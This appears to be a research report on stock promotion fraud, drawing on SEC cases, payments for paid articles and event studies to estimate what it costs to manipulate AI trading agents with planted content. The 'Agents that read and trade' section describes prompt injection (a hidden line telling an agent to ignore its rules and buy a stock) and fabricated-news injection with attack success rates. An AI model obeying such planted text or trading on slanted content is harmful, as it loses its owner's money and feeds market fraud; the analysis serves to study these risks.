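# What stock promotion fraud reveals about the cost of manipulating AI agents through content

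## How stock promotion works and how its cost can be measured

Stock promotion means publicising a company's shares to get other people to buy them. Much of it is lawful. In the fraudulent form, called a pump-and-dump, promoters use publicity to raise the price of shares they bought or received earlier, so that they can sell them for more. They have done this through newsletters, radio programmes, email, investment websites and social media. Regulators and prosecutors have taken many of them to court, and the case files often record how much the promoters paid for content and how much they made from it.

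Some readers of these channels are now AI agents that trade. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) notes that in 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. If an article that draws in a human buyer can also draw in an agent, the recorded prices of such articles are a starting point for estimating the cost of manipulating an agent. How useful those prices are depends on what "cost" means and on how promotion makes money.

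### From cheap shares to sale

FINRA's *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams* (2025), published by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, divides a scheme into a setup, a pump and a dump. During the setup, the promoters choose a company and quietly acquire a large part of its public float, the shares that ordinary investors can trade. Some buy on the open market, while others get their stock privately from the company at what the SEC, the federal securities regulator, calls "a very low cost".

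Promoters pump a stock by circulating articles, emails and chat-group messages that hint at a technical breakthrough or a large contract, or that merely praise the company. Readers buy and the price goes up. The rise attracts momentum investors, who buy a stock because its price has recently climbed and may recommend it to others. The promoters then dump the stock by selling to these buyers. The selling and the crash that follows can take seconds, according to FINRA, so most other holders have no time to get out.

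The Tenth Circuit (2005), a federal appeals court, described a small example in *United States v. Wenger*. Jerome Wenger published a newsletter and hosted a radio show, both called The Next SuperStock. He offered to promote PanWorld Minerals International for his standard fee of $15,000. The company had no cash to pay him, so he agreed to take 5.5 million of its shares. He had received 2.1 million by April 1994 and began selling that spring. In June he told listeners that the stock was going up and gave newsletter readers reasons to buy. By the end of the summer he had sold over a million shares for more than $100,000.

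Payment in shares makes it hard to tell how much a promoter was paid. Wenger's quoted fee was $15,000, but the judges valued the stock he received at nearly $100,000. The value of the fee also depends partly on the outcome, because the shares are worth more if the promotion works.

### Why promoters choose small companies

Price impact is how far buying or selling a given amount moves a security's price, and it is largest where few people trade. Suppose $20,000 of a stock trades on an ordinary day. Forty readers of a promotion who each buy $500 of it would double that day's trading. The same purchases would be a negligible share of trading in a stock that trades $5 billion a day. The SEC tells investors that a trade of any size can have a large percentage effect on the price of many microcap stocks, which are shares in the smallest public companies. Reliable information about these companies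 is also scarce, so readers have little to check a promoter's claims against.

*Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) examines 142 manipulation cases from the SEC's litigation releases from 1990 to 2001. Most took place in small, illiquid markets such as the OTC Bulletin Board and the Pink Sheets, where unlisted companies trade under lighter disclosure rules. Prices rose during the manipulation and fell afterwards. The manipulators were typically insiders, brokers or other people who plausibly knew more than other investors. The sample includes only schemes that the SEC found and pursued, so it is a poor guide to how often promotion fails.

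Thin trading also makes it hard for a promoter who owns a large part of the float to sell without driving the price back down. Content therefore helps the promoter by attracting buyers as well as by lifting the price. Aggarwal and Wu found that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, was higher in manipulated stocks than in a matched sample, which fits this account. The range of targets has widened since their study, and FINRA staff have increasingly seen fraudsters pick low-priced stocks on national exchanges, including some too large to count as microcaps.

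### The disclosure rule, and fraud without a false fact

Touting means publicising a security in return for payment from the company that issued it, an underwriter or a dealer. Section 17(b) of the US Securities Act of 1933 makes it unlawful to publish a description of a security for such payment, direct or indirect, without fully disclosing the payment and its amount. The House committee behind the act had in mind the "tipster sheet" and newspaper articles whose opinions seemed unbiased but had been paid for.

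A promoter's sincerity is no defence. Wenger argued that the rule violated his freedom of speech, and the Tenth Circuit answered that Congress was concerned with what the public knew, regardless of what the promoter believed. The court also defended the duty to state the amount, reasoning that readers weigh a recommendation by how much its author stands to gain.

It is less clear whether the promoter must also name the payer. In *In the Matter of Alexander Kon* (2017), SEC enforcement lawyers described a one-day campaign on four websites for $25,000. Kon disclosed the sum but attributed it to a "third party", who was the son of the company's chief executive. The lawyers argued that Kon broke the rule by hiding that the money came from the issuer. But in 2013 a federal district court in Florida had held that disclosing the fact and amount of payment was enough. Under either reading, section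 17(b) does not apply when a shareholder who is not an issuer, underwriter or dealer pays for articles with his own money.

General fraud law covers part of that gap. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibit deception in connection with buying or selling securities, including leaving out a material fact when its absence makes the rest misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under this law, a jury convicted Wenger a second time, for recommending PanWorld while hiding his own sales. Listeners testified that they would not have bought the stock if they had known he was selling.

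An article can thus be part of a fraud even if every statement in it about the company is true. The clearest example is the SEC's *In the Matter of Galena Biopharma, Inc. and Mark J. Ahn* (2017), one of the cases in its *27 Firms and Individuals Charged With Fraudulent Promotion of Stocks* (2017). Galena, a drug company, paid two promotion firms whose writers produced more than a hundred favourable publications. The SEC charged fraud because the writers posed as independent, and more than forty times expressly denied being paid by anyone other than the website publishing their work. It did not allege that the information about Galena was false. Galena and its chief executive settled without admitting or denying the findings.

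For this reason, placed content is a more useful category than false news. It covers any text that someone publishes to influence readers while hiding an interest in the result, whether the text is true or false. A fact-checker who compared such an article with the company's filings might find no errors.

### Measuring what the content did to the price

A promoted stock that rises 9% in a day may have risen with the whole market. Economists separate the two with an event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, defines the abnormal return as the actual return minus the normal return, the one to expect had the event not happened. A common way to estimate the normal return is the market model:

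normal return = α + β × market return

Here β is how strongly the stock tends to move with the market, and α is its average return when the market return is zero. The researcher estimates both over a period before the event, such as the preceding 120 trading days, and then applies them to the event window, the days around publication.

In an invented example, the earlier data give α = 0.1% and β = 1.4. On the day an article appears, the market rises 1% and the stock rises 9%. The normal return is 0.1% + 1.4 × 1% = 1.5%, so the abnormal return is 9% − 1.5% = 7.5%.

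An abnormal return of 7.5% after a single article could be due to chance, because small stocks move for many reasons. If the stock's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4%, the usual test requires a move of about 7.8% (1.96 standard deviations) to rule out chance at the conventional level, so 7.5% is not enough. An average of 7.5% over a hundred unrelated articles would pass easily, because the threshold for the average is a tenth as high, about 0.8%. Studies of promotion therefore need many events, and a court case about one stock seldom establishes how much the content contributed.

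If the abnormal returns over the next two weeks add up to −6%, most of the rise has gone, which suggests that the article attracted buyers without adding lasting information about the company's value.

An event study cannot by itself separate the effects of causes that occur at the same time. In the Kon case, the company's press releases, the website campaign and a jump in price and trading volume all coincided, so no calculation from daily prices could show how much of that jump the $25,000 caused. Laboratory markets avoid some of this problem. Brian Kluger and Mehmet Saglam ran experimental markets in which traders could post messages. According to their abstract, reprinted in Charles River Associates' *Insider Trading Market Manipulation Literature Watch 2025Q4* (2026), informed traders who posted misleading messages often succeeded in moving prices and earned substantially more than other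 informed traders. Uninformed traders who tried deception generally made no profit.

### Agents that read and trade

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. An LLM agent uses an LLM to gather information and take actions, such as placing an order, without approval of each step. Wang and Saxena define a trading agent that receives market data each day, as well as text from news, social media and company reports. It then decides whether to buy, sell or hold, how many shares to trade, and at what prices to close the position.

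Retrieval is the step that selects which outside text the model will read, perhaps the top few headlines for each stock. An article that is not selected has no effect on the agent's decision, however persuasive it is.

Text can mislead an agent in two ways. Prompt injection gives the agent text that it treats as instructions, such as a hidden line on a web page telling it to ignore its rules and buy a certain stock. Information injection gives it false or slanted content that it treats as evidence, such as an invented report that the police have arrested a chief executive. This is the counterpart of stock promotion, because the agent does what its owner asked and trades on the news, but the news is false or slanted. In Wang and Saxena's experiments, fabricated news had an average success rate of 62%, compared with 14% for prompt injection.

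The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the injected content changes the agent's decision. Researchers can run the same agent on the same data with and without the planted item, so they can observe its effect directly, whereas an event study has to estimate the effect of a promotion. However, they observe the effect on a decision, not on a price. Wang and Saxena also count any change in the action or the number of shares as a success. A promoter who needs buyers gains nothing when an agent switches from buying to holding, so a success rate defined this way can overstate how useful the attack is to the promoter.

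### Four meanings of cost

A hypothetical scheme helps distinguish the quantities. A promoter buys 500,000 shares at $0.40, for $200,000, and pays for ten articles at $500 each. The stock rises 20% to $0.48 while the overall market stays flat. Suppose also that 250 trading agents retrieve the articles and one in five changes its decision as a result, for a total of 50 changed decisions.

| Meaning of "cost" | Calculation | In the example |
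|---|---|---|
| Placement cost | Price of getting one item written and published | $500 |
| Cost of a price move | Spending on content divided by the abnormal return | $250 per percentage point |
| Cost per changed decision | Placement cost divided by the expected number of decisions changed | $5,000 ÷ 50 = $100 |
| Full cost | Placement cost plus capital tied up, trading costs and expected penalties | $42,000 |

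The articles cost $5,000, and financing $200,000 for a month at 1% costs another $2,000. Selling half a million shares pushes the price down, so the promoter gets an average of $0.44 a share instead of $0.48 and gives up $20,000. A 5% chance of a $300,000 penalty adds an expected cost of $15,000. The total is $42,000 against a paper gain of $40,000, so the promoter can expect to lose $2,000 despite spending little on articles.

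Real cases show the same gap between the cost of the content and the cost of the rest of the scheme. In the Tenth Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jonathan Curshen* (2010), the content was about 35 anonymous posts on internet message boards. The account through which Curshen traded the stock received 125,000 shares from the company's side and bought at least 57,200 more for $83,523. The trial court later ordered him to give up $66,235.

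Placement cost is the easiest of these quantities to carry over from human investors to agents, provided that agents' retrieval reaches the website, because a writer or website charges the same whoever reads the result. The cost of a price move is harder to carry over because it depends on how many people read the item, how many believed it and how much money they put in, and each of those may differ for agents. Court files almost never yield a cost per changed decision, because nobody counted the decisions. A few of Wenger's listeners testified that they had bought, but what the rest did is unknown. Agents' decisions, by contrast, are easy to count in an experiment, but their effect on prices is largely unmeasured.

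The promoter bears most of the full cost regardless of the audience. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who has no capital or brokerage account and can only post. But to explain why any changed decision is worth something, they give the example of an attacker who first sells the stock short, betting that its price will fall. Short selling requires both capital and a brokerage account.

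## What companies paid for favourable articles

The SEC announced its case against Galena on 10 April 2017, along with several related cases. These cases are a good source of prices because the promoters sent invoices and discussed their fees by email. According to the SEC's *Payments for Bullish Articles on Stocks Must Be Disclosed to Investors* (2017), the 27 defendants were three public companies, seven promotion or communications firms, two chief executives, six other people at the firms and nine writers. *SEC targets fake stock news on financial websites* (Stempel, 2017) reported that the SEC had found more than 450 problem articles, more than 250 of which falsely said that the writer was not being paid. The SEC did not charge any of the websites.

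Seventeen defendants settled immediately. A promotion firm called DreamTeam, like Galena, neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The other ten went to court: the promotion firms Lidingo Holdings and CSIR Group, four people who ran or worked for those firms, and four writers. Most of the evidence about these ten consists of allegations in the SEC's complaints. One Lidingo writer consented to a judgment without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2018), as did the three other people in that case (SEC, 2020). In the CSIR case, a court entered final judgments against the firm and three of the people in March 2018, according to the SEC's *Promoters Barred From Penny Stock Offerings* (2018).

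### From the company to the promotion firm

Galena hired Lidingo in January 2012. The SEC (2017) alleged in its complaint against Lidingo that Kamilla Bjorlin, an actress, owned and ran the firm, that Andrew Hodge helped her manage the writers, and that Manish Singh, a drug company executive, found the clients. The SEC found that Galena paid Lidingo $20,000 a month through April 2013, and again from that August through February 2014. Those 23 payments total $460,000, and a $20,000 bonus in April 2012 brings the total to $480,000 in cash. Lidingo and its writers produced more than 90 articles about Galena, so the company paid about $5,300 for each.

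That figure excludes stock options. Galena's second contract gave Lidingo options to buy 250,000 shares. The full grant would have been worth $250,000, or about $2,800 an article, for every dollar the share price was above the exercise price. In November 2013 Hodge told Galena's executives that Lidingo's costs had exceeded its fees for more than three months and that it made its income from the equity. He was asking for options that Galena owed the firm, so he had a reason to make the cash sound inadequate.

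The monthly fee also covered posts on stock message boards. On the day Galena announced a share offering in September 2013, its chief executive, Mark Ahn, sent Lidingo talking points with the instruction "Please own the boards!" Lidingo forwarded them to one of its paid writers to post.

Lidingo's other clients paid quite different amounts per article. The SEC found that ImmunoCellular Therapeutics paid it more than $230,000 for over 50 articles, or about $4,600 each. *SEC Cracks Down on “Fake Biotech News”* (Keown, 2017) reports that Lion Biotechnologies paid more than $230,000 plus 50,000 shares. But the SEC's complaint lists only "at least 12" articles about Lion, or about $19,000 each, excluding the shares. Singh was chief executive of each company while Lidingo was promoting it, and his firm, Lavos, shared in Lidingo's income. Neither company was bargaining with an outsider, so these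 payments are weak evidence of a market price.

The SEC's totals are minimums, and some are probably far too low. The SEC alleged that Lidingo received at least $1 million in cash and equity for more than 400 articles, which would be about $2,500 each. But the cash from Galena, ImmunoCellular and Lion alone comes to $940,000, and NeoStem, the subject of at least 100 more articles, also paid in cash and equity.

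DreamTeam sold social media, marketing and branding services for a fixed period. Galena paid it $50,000 to cover 90 days and then another 150 days, and DreamTeam paid writers for four articles about Galena. That works out to $12,500 an article, which is surely too high because it assumes DreamTeam's other services were worth nothing. Another drug company, CytRx, paid DreamTeam $65,000 and got $27,500 back when it cancelled, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of CytRx Corporation* (2017).

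CytRx also used a method that may have been cheaper. It drafted a report about itself, and the publisher of an investment report emailed a largely identical version to his subscribers. He then posted it as an article on Seeking Alpha, a website that publishes contributors' articles about stocks. The SEC mentioned no payment to him.

CSIR's prices are the clearest because it sold articles by the piece. In its complaint against CSIR, the SEC (2017) alleged that InterCloud Systems paid $1,500 for one article and Anavex Life Sciences paid $5,500 for three. An unnamed company had earlier paid $10,000 for at least five articles from Dunedin, the firm whose promotion business CSIR took over. From October 2013 to March 2014, CSIR received at least $26,000 for at least 12 articles, or about $2,200 each. Using two middlemen seems to have cost more. Earlier in 2013, two clients paid CSIR over $20,000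 for four articles, or over $5,000 each, and CSIR then ordered the articles from Dunedin.

### From the promotion firm to the writer

Writers received much less. DreamTeam paid for 39 articles about 13 companies, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Michael A. McCarthy, The DreamTeam Group, LLC* (2017), which gives the price of two of them. On 1 August 2013, DreamTeam asked a writer for "an extra good article" on Galena. The article appeared on Seeking Alpha on 6 August under the name Wonderful Wizard, and DreamTeam sent the writer a cheque for $300 on 9 August.

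The other article was a rush job because CytRx wanted a piece about trial results that it would announce the next day. DreamTeam contacted a writer, who passed the work to a subcontractor, and within hours a draft was going back and forth with CytRx. The article appeared on 12 December 2013, and DreamTeam paid the writer $300. The subcontractor's share is unknown.

The SEC alleged that Wonderful Wizard was one of Thomas Meyer's pseudonyms. Meyer received at least $26,000 from several firms for at least 40 articles, an average of about $650, so $300 was well below his usual fee. Another writer, John Mylant, averaged about $400 ($6,000 for 15 pieces) but charged CSIR $725 for a single blog post. DreamTeam also paid Meyer $200 for referring Mylant to write one article. Referral fees like this add to the cost of placing an article but are not included in the writer's price.

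Lidingo typically paid its main writers salaries. The SEC alleged that Vincent Cassano received at least $27,000 for at least 35 articles, or about $770 each. Lavos had previously paid him at least $6,700 for at least five similar articles on the same website, or about $1,340 each. Brian Nichols received at least $200,000. He wrote at least 90 articles under his own name and more than 25 that Lidingo published under invented names, an average of about $1,740 per article. His pay included bonuses, and he helped plan the campaigns and wrote marketing material for Lidingo.

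| Payment | Amount | Articles | Per article | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galena to Lidingo | At least $480,000, plus options | More than 90 | $5,300 | Settled findings |
| ImmunoCellular to Lidingo | More than $230,000 | More than 50 | $4,600 | Settled findings |
| Galena to DreamTeam | $50,000 | 4 | $12,500 | Settled findings |
| Six clients to CSIR | At least $26,000 | At least 12 | $2,200 | Allegations |
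| Anavex to CSIR | $5,500 | 3 | $1,830 | Allegations |
| InterCloud to CSIR | $1,500 | 1 | $1,500 | Allegations |
| Lidingo to Nichols | At least $200,000 | About 115 | $1,740 | Allegations |
| Lidingo to Cassano | At least $27,000 | At least 35 | $770 | Allegations |
| Several firms to Meyer | At least $26,000 | At least 40 | $650 | Allegations |
| Several firms to Mylant | At least $6,000 | At least 15 | $400 | Allegations |
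| DreamTeam to a writer | $300 | 1 | $300 | Settled findings |

Most of these averages divide a minimum payment by a minimum number of articles, so the true price could be higher or lower. The sums that courts later ordered the writers to pay don't show which. The SEC (2018) reported that Meyer had to give up $41,185 in gains and interest, which suggests that he earned more than $26,000. But Nichols had to pay $133,703, including penalties, well under the $200,000 that he allegedly received.

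Managing the writers cost about as much as the writing. Hodge received at least $340,000 from Lidingo, or about $850 for each of its roughly 400 articles. CSIR paid its consultant Herina Ayot at least $9,375, or nearly $600 for each of 16 pieces, to find writers and pass drafts between them and the clients. A company could have saved this money by hiring a writer directly, but would have had to do the recruiting, editing and scheduling itself.

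### What the money bought besides text

The firms were selling access to websites that investors read. Seeking Alpha advertised that its articles "frequently move stocks". When one DreamTeam writer recommended another site whose readers were more interested in small companies, DreamTeam replied that its clients really wanted to be on Seeking Alpha, the SEC found.

Until June 2012, Seeking Alpha accepted paid articles if the writer disclosed the payment. It then banned them and made contributors choose between two statements when they submitted an article. One choice automatically added a line saying that the author was not receiving compensation for it. In effect, a paid writer could publish there only by lying. The SEC alleged that more than 200 of the articles Lidingo arranged on the site carried the false statement.

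DreamTeam responded to the ban by saying that it paid writers for research and left them to decide whether to publish. But the SEC found that it never paid under this arrangement unless the writer had published or at least submitted an article. In January 2014 Seeking Alpha asked DreamTeam about a "troubling pattern" of articles on its clients. Michael McCarthy, who owned DreamTeam, had an employee reply that the firm was not paying the site's contributors to publish.

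The need for secrecy reduced the supply of writers. Singh turned down candidates on Bjorlin's lists who insisted on disclosing their pay, including one with a professional qualification in financial analysis. Lidingo asked at least two writers to sign agreements that prevented them from revealing their pay. Singh objected that disclosures would "discredit the validity of these articles". Cassano wanted to disclose because his lawyer had warned him about future problems, and he told Bjorlin that "it's the writer that's on the hook", but he agreed to leave the disclosures out. At least some of the writers' pay was therefore for taking a legal risk.

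Lidingo also invented experts. The SEC alleged that it published at least 140 articles itself under at least ten false names. One of these authors, The Swiss Trader, supposedly had an MBA and a physics degree, and another, Amy Baldwin, supposedly assessed risk for a very large corporation. The people Meyer invented included Christine Andrews, a fund manager with almost 20 years of experience.

An established account was valuable because it took time to build. In January 2013 a reader of Seeking Alpha noticed that Nichols and four other authors had similar writing styles. Nichols suggested that Lidingo open two new accounts and use them to write about clients only "after the accounts build credibility". Bjorlin asked him to start building up any other accounts he had. She also worried about spoiling the existing ones. After The Swiss Trader published an article based on a client's notes, she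 told Singh that the article was "too pumpy" and that perhaps they should kill off the character.

A new account without a history was much easier to get. Seeking Alpha blocked Mylant in February 2014. He came back as Justin Gallagher, with a false address and telephone number and a photograph from the internet. The SEC alleged that by 24 February he had published an article about Anavex under that name. Seeking Alpha allowed only one account per person but evidently could not enforce the rule reliably.

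Its editors were a more serious obstacle because they were wary of very small companies. Ayot told Anavex that Gallagher's article would run to about 2,200 words and not mention the company until the second half, since the site would reject anything too obviously about such a small stock. CSIR quoted another company $1,500 for an article on the grounds that it covered several stocks. When the editors objected that Pressure BioSciences had paid for promotion before, Mylant put the piece on his own blog on the site and charged $725 for it. The client got a weaker placement than it had wanted, so the price per published piece can understate the cost of getting into the intended channel.

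Clients usually had a say in the text. Bjorlin sent Ahn a draft and told him to add anything he wanted, and CytRx edited and approved three articles shortly before a share offering. As with Galena, the SEC did not allege that the information about CytRx was false. But Nichols allegedly claimed in many articles that he owned a stock when he did not.

A promoter who wanted to reach AI agents would not need to buy all of this. A language model can now write an article for very little, so the cost of the text has probably fallen the most since 2014. But even DreamTeam's $300 also paid for the use of the writer's account, and an article meant for agents that read Seeking Alpha would still have to get past the same editors. Invented credentials helped persuade people, but they would affect an agent's decision only if the agent saw them and gave them weight.

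### Galena's share price

On 29 July 2013, when Galena's stock closed at $1.78, Ahn offered Lidingo $20,000 a month for three months, with nine more months if the price passed $3.00 within 90 days. On 13 November, Nichols reported that the stock had just crossed $3.00. It had risen 69% in 107 days, too late to meet the target, but Ahn still authorised payment for another quarter. In January 2014, Nichols prepared a marketing piece claiming that the stock had risen 925% while Lidingo worked for Galena.

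The SEC also described Galena's price in January 2014 as "inflated by the promotion scheme", but it gave no calculation. The figures are raw prices, not abnormal returns, and depend heavily on the starting date. Galena closed at $1.95 on 20 March 2012, in the third month of Lidingo's first contract. The company kept paying for promotion until April 2013, but by late July 2013 the stock was below $1.95. Someone who looked only at those 16 months might conclude that the articles had no effect.

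Company news may also have caused the rise. During the later campaign, Galena was preparing to launch a drug called Abstral and announced a share offering. Promoters also timed articles to coincide with news, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate. DreamTeam ordered an article on CytRx on 10 December 2013, and it appeared two days later under a headline saying that the stock was surging on its trial results. The article may have attracted more buyers, but the results alone gave investors a reason to buy.

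Nichols's own trades are weak evidence for the same reason. The SEC alleged that he published two favourable articles about Galena on 21 March 2012 and bought 1,000 shares that day. In one article he said he would hold his shares for larger gains over the next few months. He sold 990 of them the next day for a profit of about $1,000. But the stock was already rising and, according to his other article, Galena had just won a patent. He made about $500 from a similar one-day trade in ImmunoCellular that week. Neither trade is evidence of how his other trades turned out, or of what the prices would have done without him.

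The promoters talked as if articles moved share prices. Nichols once held back a draft because he thought it would not move Galena's price, and Bjorlin proposed in response that they pay bonuses for articles that had an impact. When Ahn delayed giving Lidingo options, Bjorlin suggested to Singh that they let the price drop. The promoters had an interest in believing that articles worked, or at least in having clients believe it. One customer was less convinced. The SEC alleged that an executive at the company that had bought at least five articles for $10,000 asked, "Where is the ROI [return on investment]?"

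The size of the audience is mostly unknown. The SEC gave a view count for one article, about Advanced Medical Isotope, which received 6,658 views on Seeking Alpha in two days and also appeared on other sites. If the article cost $770, Cassano's average, each of those views cost about 12 cents. At the $5,300 that Galena paid Lidingo per article, each would have cost about 80 cents.

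## How far paid and false articles move prices

Two groups of finance researchers have studied how investors reacted to the articles in the SEC's cases. Both found that the articles drew attention, but they disagree about whether investors traded on them more than on honest articles. Research on negative articles covers much larger companies, whose share prices fell by about 1% on average. When the author used a pen name, prices recovered about a third of the loss within a week.

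### Trading and prices after paid articles

Much of the sample in Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner's *Fake News* (2019) came from Rick Pearson, a Seeking Alpha contributor. A public relations firm had offered to pay him to write promotional articles without disclosing the payment. Pearson went undercover, collected more than a hundred articles by other paid writers and gave the evidence to the SEC. The researchers combined 111 of the articles he collected with 60 that the SEC had identified. The resulting 171 articles were written by 20 authors about 47 companies. The researchers left out companies that traded only over the counter, so their results don't cover the thinly traded markets where Aggarwal and Wu found most manipulation.

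Kogan and colleagues call the articles fake because the writers hid that they were paid and, according to the researchers, knew that some of what they wrote was wrong. For example, a 2013 article announced that Biozone had developed a better way to deliver drugs, but the SEC alleged that the company had given up on the technology in mid-2012. The SEC made no such allegation about Galena, so the sample probably includes both false articles and accurate ones whose writers hid that they were paid.

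For each article, Kogan and colleagues compared the stock's total trading volume over three days, starting with the day of publication, to its average over roughly the previous six months. An ordinary article on Seeking Alpha or Motley Fool, a similar website, raised the logarithm of this volume by 0.38. A fake article raised it by a further 0.50. They describe the extra effect as more than 50%, although a rise of 0.50 in the logarithm is an increase of about 65%.

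They also say in their introduction that fake articles raised volatility, meaning price swings beyond those of similar stocks, by about 40%. But in their results section, about 40% is the effect of articles of all kinds, and the effect of fake ones is far larger. The 40% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of what paid articles did.

Prices rose only at the smallest companies, which would rank in the bottom tenth of the New York Stock Exchange by size. According to the introduction, these prices rose 8% on average over six months, then reversed completely and were down 2.5% by the end of the year. According to the results section, they rose up to 13% after about 60 days and were down 5% after a year. The 13% is the difference in returns between fake and non-fake articles, measured from the day after publication, so it excludes any jump on the day itself. Somewhat larger companies lost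 value from the start, and the sample contained no large ones. The published version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), also concludes that the fraudulent articles raised prices and trading by retail investors.

Chance could account for some of this rise. If these stocks' daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4%, as in the first section's example, and the 47 companies move independently, the average abnormal return would have to exceed about 9% after 60 trading days, or 13% after six months, to be statistically significant at the usual level. A 13% rise at 60 days would be significant, but an 8% rise at six months would not. The real thresholds are probably higher, because only some of the 47 were among the smallest companies and about four-fifths of the articles were about healthcare companies, whose shares tend to move together.

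After the reversal, prices may have ended below their starting point because investors punished the companies, or because the articles delayed a fall that would have happened anyway. Either way, a months-long rise leaves much more time to sell than the sudden crashes FINRA describes.

A bigger problem is that companies often issued press releases and SEC filings alongside the articles, as with Galena and CytRx. In Kogan and colleagues' data on articles of all kinds, an article seemed to raise the logarithm of trading volume by 0.86 without controls, but by only 0.38 after controlling for filings, press releases and the previous day's trading. Even these controls record only whether a company issued a press release, not how good the news was.

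Galena shows how much money could be at stake. Between August 2013 and February 2014, twelve of its paid articles appeared and the stock rose from about $2 to over $7. In September 2013, the company sold 17.5 million units of stock for $32.6 million after costs. Early in 2014, seven insiders sold most of their shares for more than $16 million in less than a month. These sums are many times what Galena paid for promotion, though company news may account for some of the rise in price.

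### Comparison with similar companies

Clarke, Chen and colleagues, in *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, took more care to compare similar companies. They began with 322 observations of fake articles from the cases that the SEC announced in April 2017. The companies in these articles had an average market value of $41.3 million, roughly a thousandth of the average for companies with legitimate articles, according to Advisor Perspectives, a publication for financial advisers that reported on an early draft. In the month before an article appeared, their shares had gained an average of 12% more than expected, though the median was only 2.5%. Clarke and colleagues paired 248 of the fake articles with 248 legitimate ones about companies of similar size, industry, profitability, debt and recent performance.

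An early draft of *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* reports that fake articles got about 82% more page views than legitimate ones. According to the paper's abstract, trading volume rose less after fake articles than after legitimate ones, and the price reaction was also smaller. The early draft had found no statistical difference between the two price reactions.

| | Kogan and colleagues (2019) | Clarke and colleagues |
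|---|---|---|
| Fake articles | 171, about 47 companies listed on exchanges | 322 observations, 248 of them matched |
| Comparison | Other articles on Seeking Alpha and Motley Fool | 248 articles about similar companies |
| Time window | Three days for volume, a year for prices | Short and long windows around publication |
| Trading volume | Rose more than after other articles | Rose less than after legitimate articles |
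| Price | Smallest companies rose, then fell back | Smaller reaction than to legitimate articles |

Company size probably explains much of the disagreement about volume. Kogan and colleagues' estimates imply that a fake article raised the logarithm of volume by 0.88 (0.38 + 0.50), but also that an ordinary article about one of the smallest companies raised it by 0.81. By these estimates, volume was about 7% higher after a fake article than after an ordinary one about a company that small, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is rough, because some of the promoted companies were not in the smallest group. Fake articles still had an extra effect in a further test that allowed for size, but that test assumed that an ordinary article has the same effect on companies of every size, which the researchers' other results contradict.

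*The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* (Liu and Moss, 2022) summarises a later version of Kogan and colleagues' paper as showing that investors react "as strongly" to fake news as to real news. This is weaker than the claim of an extra 50%, and closer to Clarke and colleagues' findings.

A promoter needs to know what the price would have done without the article, so the comparison with honest articles matters little. Advisor Perspectives concluded from the draft that investors had disregarded the false information, but prices could have reacted the same way to false and legitimate articles and still risen. Neither study can establish how the price would have moved otherwise, because promoters chose when to publish and which companies to write about.

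This makes the cost of a price move very uncertain. If a single article costing $5,300, the price Galena paid Lidingo, produced the full 8% rise, each percentage point cost about $660. If press releases caused most of the rise, or if several articles about the same company contributed to it, the cost was several times higher.

### Who can spot a paid article

Clarke and colleagues found no evidence that Seeking Alpha commenters could recognise fake articles. Even a correct warning would have reached few readers, since in one subset of 172 articles, only 31% had comments that even one visitor opened. Seeking Alpha's editors had only a modest ability to spot the fakes, and in the paper's early draft they scored fake articles as highly as real ones.

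Software did better in Clarke and colleagues' tests, where machine learning identified fake articles from their language. However, a few writers produced most of the articles in the SEC's cases. A program trained on those articles may partly have learned the writers' habits, and articles by a new writer or a language model might not share those habits.

Kogan and colleagues used an existing program that counts types of words. Its authenticity score draws on research suggesting that liars refer to themselves less, give fewer details about time and place, and use words such as "could" more often. The known fake articles scored 19 out of 100 on average, and other articles by the same writers scored 33. The researchers turned each score into a probability using Bayes' rule:

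P(fake | score) = P(score | fake) × P(fake) ÷ [P(score | fake) × P(fake) + P(score | genuine) × P(genuine)]

They labelled an article fake if this probability was above 20%, genuine if it was below 1%, and left the rest undecided. Tested on the 171 known fakes and 334 other articles by the same writers, the program flagged 18 articles, 17 of them fake. It missed the other 154 fakes. An AI agent that used this program to reject suspicious articles would still have read nine out of ten of the paid ones.

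The program's flags would also be right less often among typical articles than the 17 times out of 18 in that test, because a third of the test articles were fake. Kogan and colleagues estimate that only 2.8% of all Seeking Alpha articles are fake, or 28 in every 1,000. At the error rates in the test, the program would flag about three of those 28 and about three of the 972 genuine articles. This is consistent with the researchers' own estimate that flagged articles have an average probability of 45% of being fake.

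That weakens the second set of results, which covers about 350,000 articles on Seeking Alpha and Motley Fool. Over about 50 trading days, shares in the smallest companies gained 4.2% more after flagged articles than after articles labelled genuine. The difference was 5.2% over 100 days and under 1% by 150 days. Mistaken labels probably make these figures smaller than the true effect of fake articles.

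Press releases had a similar effect in the same analysis. When one of the smallest companies had issued a press release in the three days before an article, its shares gained an extra 4.4% over 50 trading days and 10.3% over 250. This gain lasted, unlike the gain after flagged articles, as one would expect if press releases more often contained real news. Insiders at these companies were more likely to buy shares around the time of flagged articles. When the articles followed insider purchases, the price had usually dropped sharply in the month before, so some of the later gain may have been a rebound.

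The results also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier draft, *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2018), reported immediate price falls at mid-size companies after flagged articles, as well as heavier trading. In the 2019 version, the analysis of flagged articles shows no reliable price effect above the smallest group of companies, and extra trading only within that group.

Liu and Moss used the same program to study when fake articles appear, applying it to 125,475 Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018. Articles flagged as fake were most frequent the day before a company announced its earnings and returned to normal levels within two days of the announcement. Articles labelled genuine peaked the day after and stayed frequent for eight days. Liu and Moss argue that people who write false articles prefer to publish just before an earnings announcement because it attracts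 readers, who can't check the article against the company's figures until they are released.

Part of this pattern may come from honest articles that the program mislabelled. A preview of the next day's earnings has to speculate, and the program treats words such as "could" as a sign of deception. Liu and Moss found that flagged articles clustered before announcements only when they discussed accounting, which would fit mislabelled previews as well as it fits their theory.

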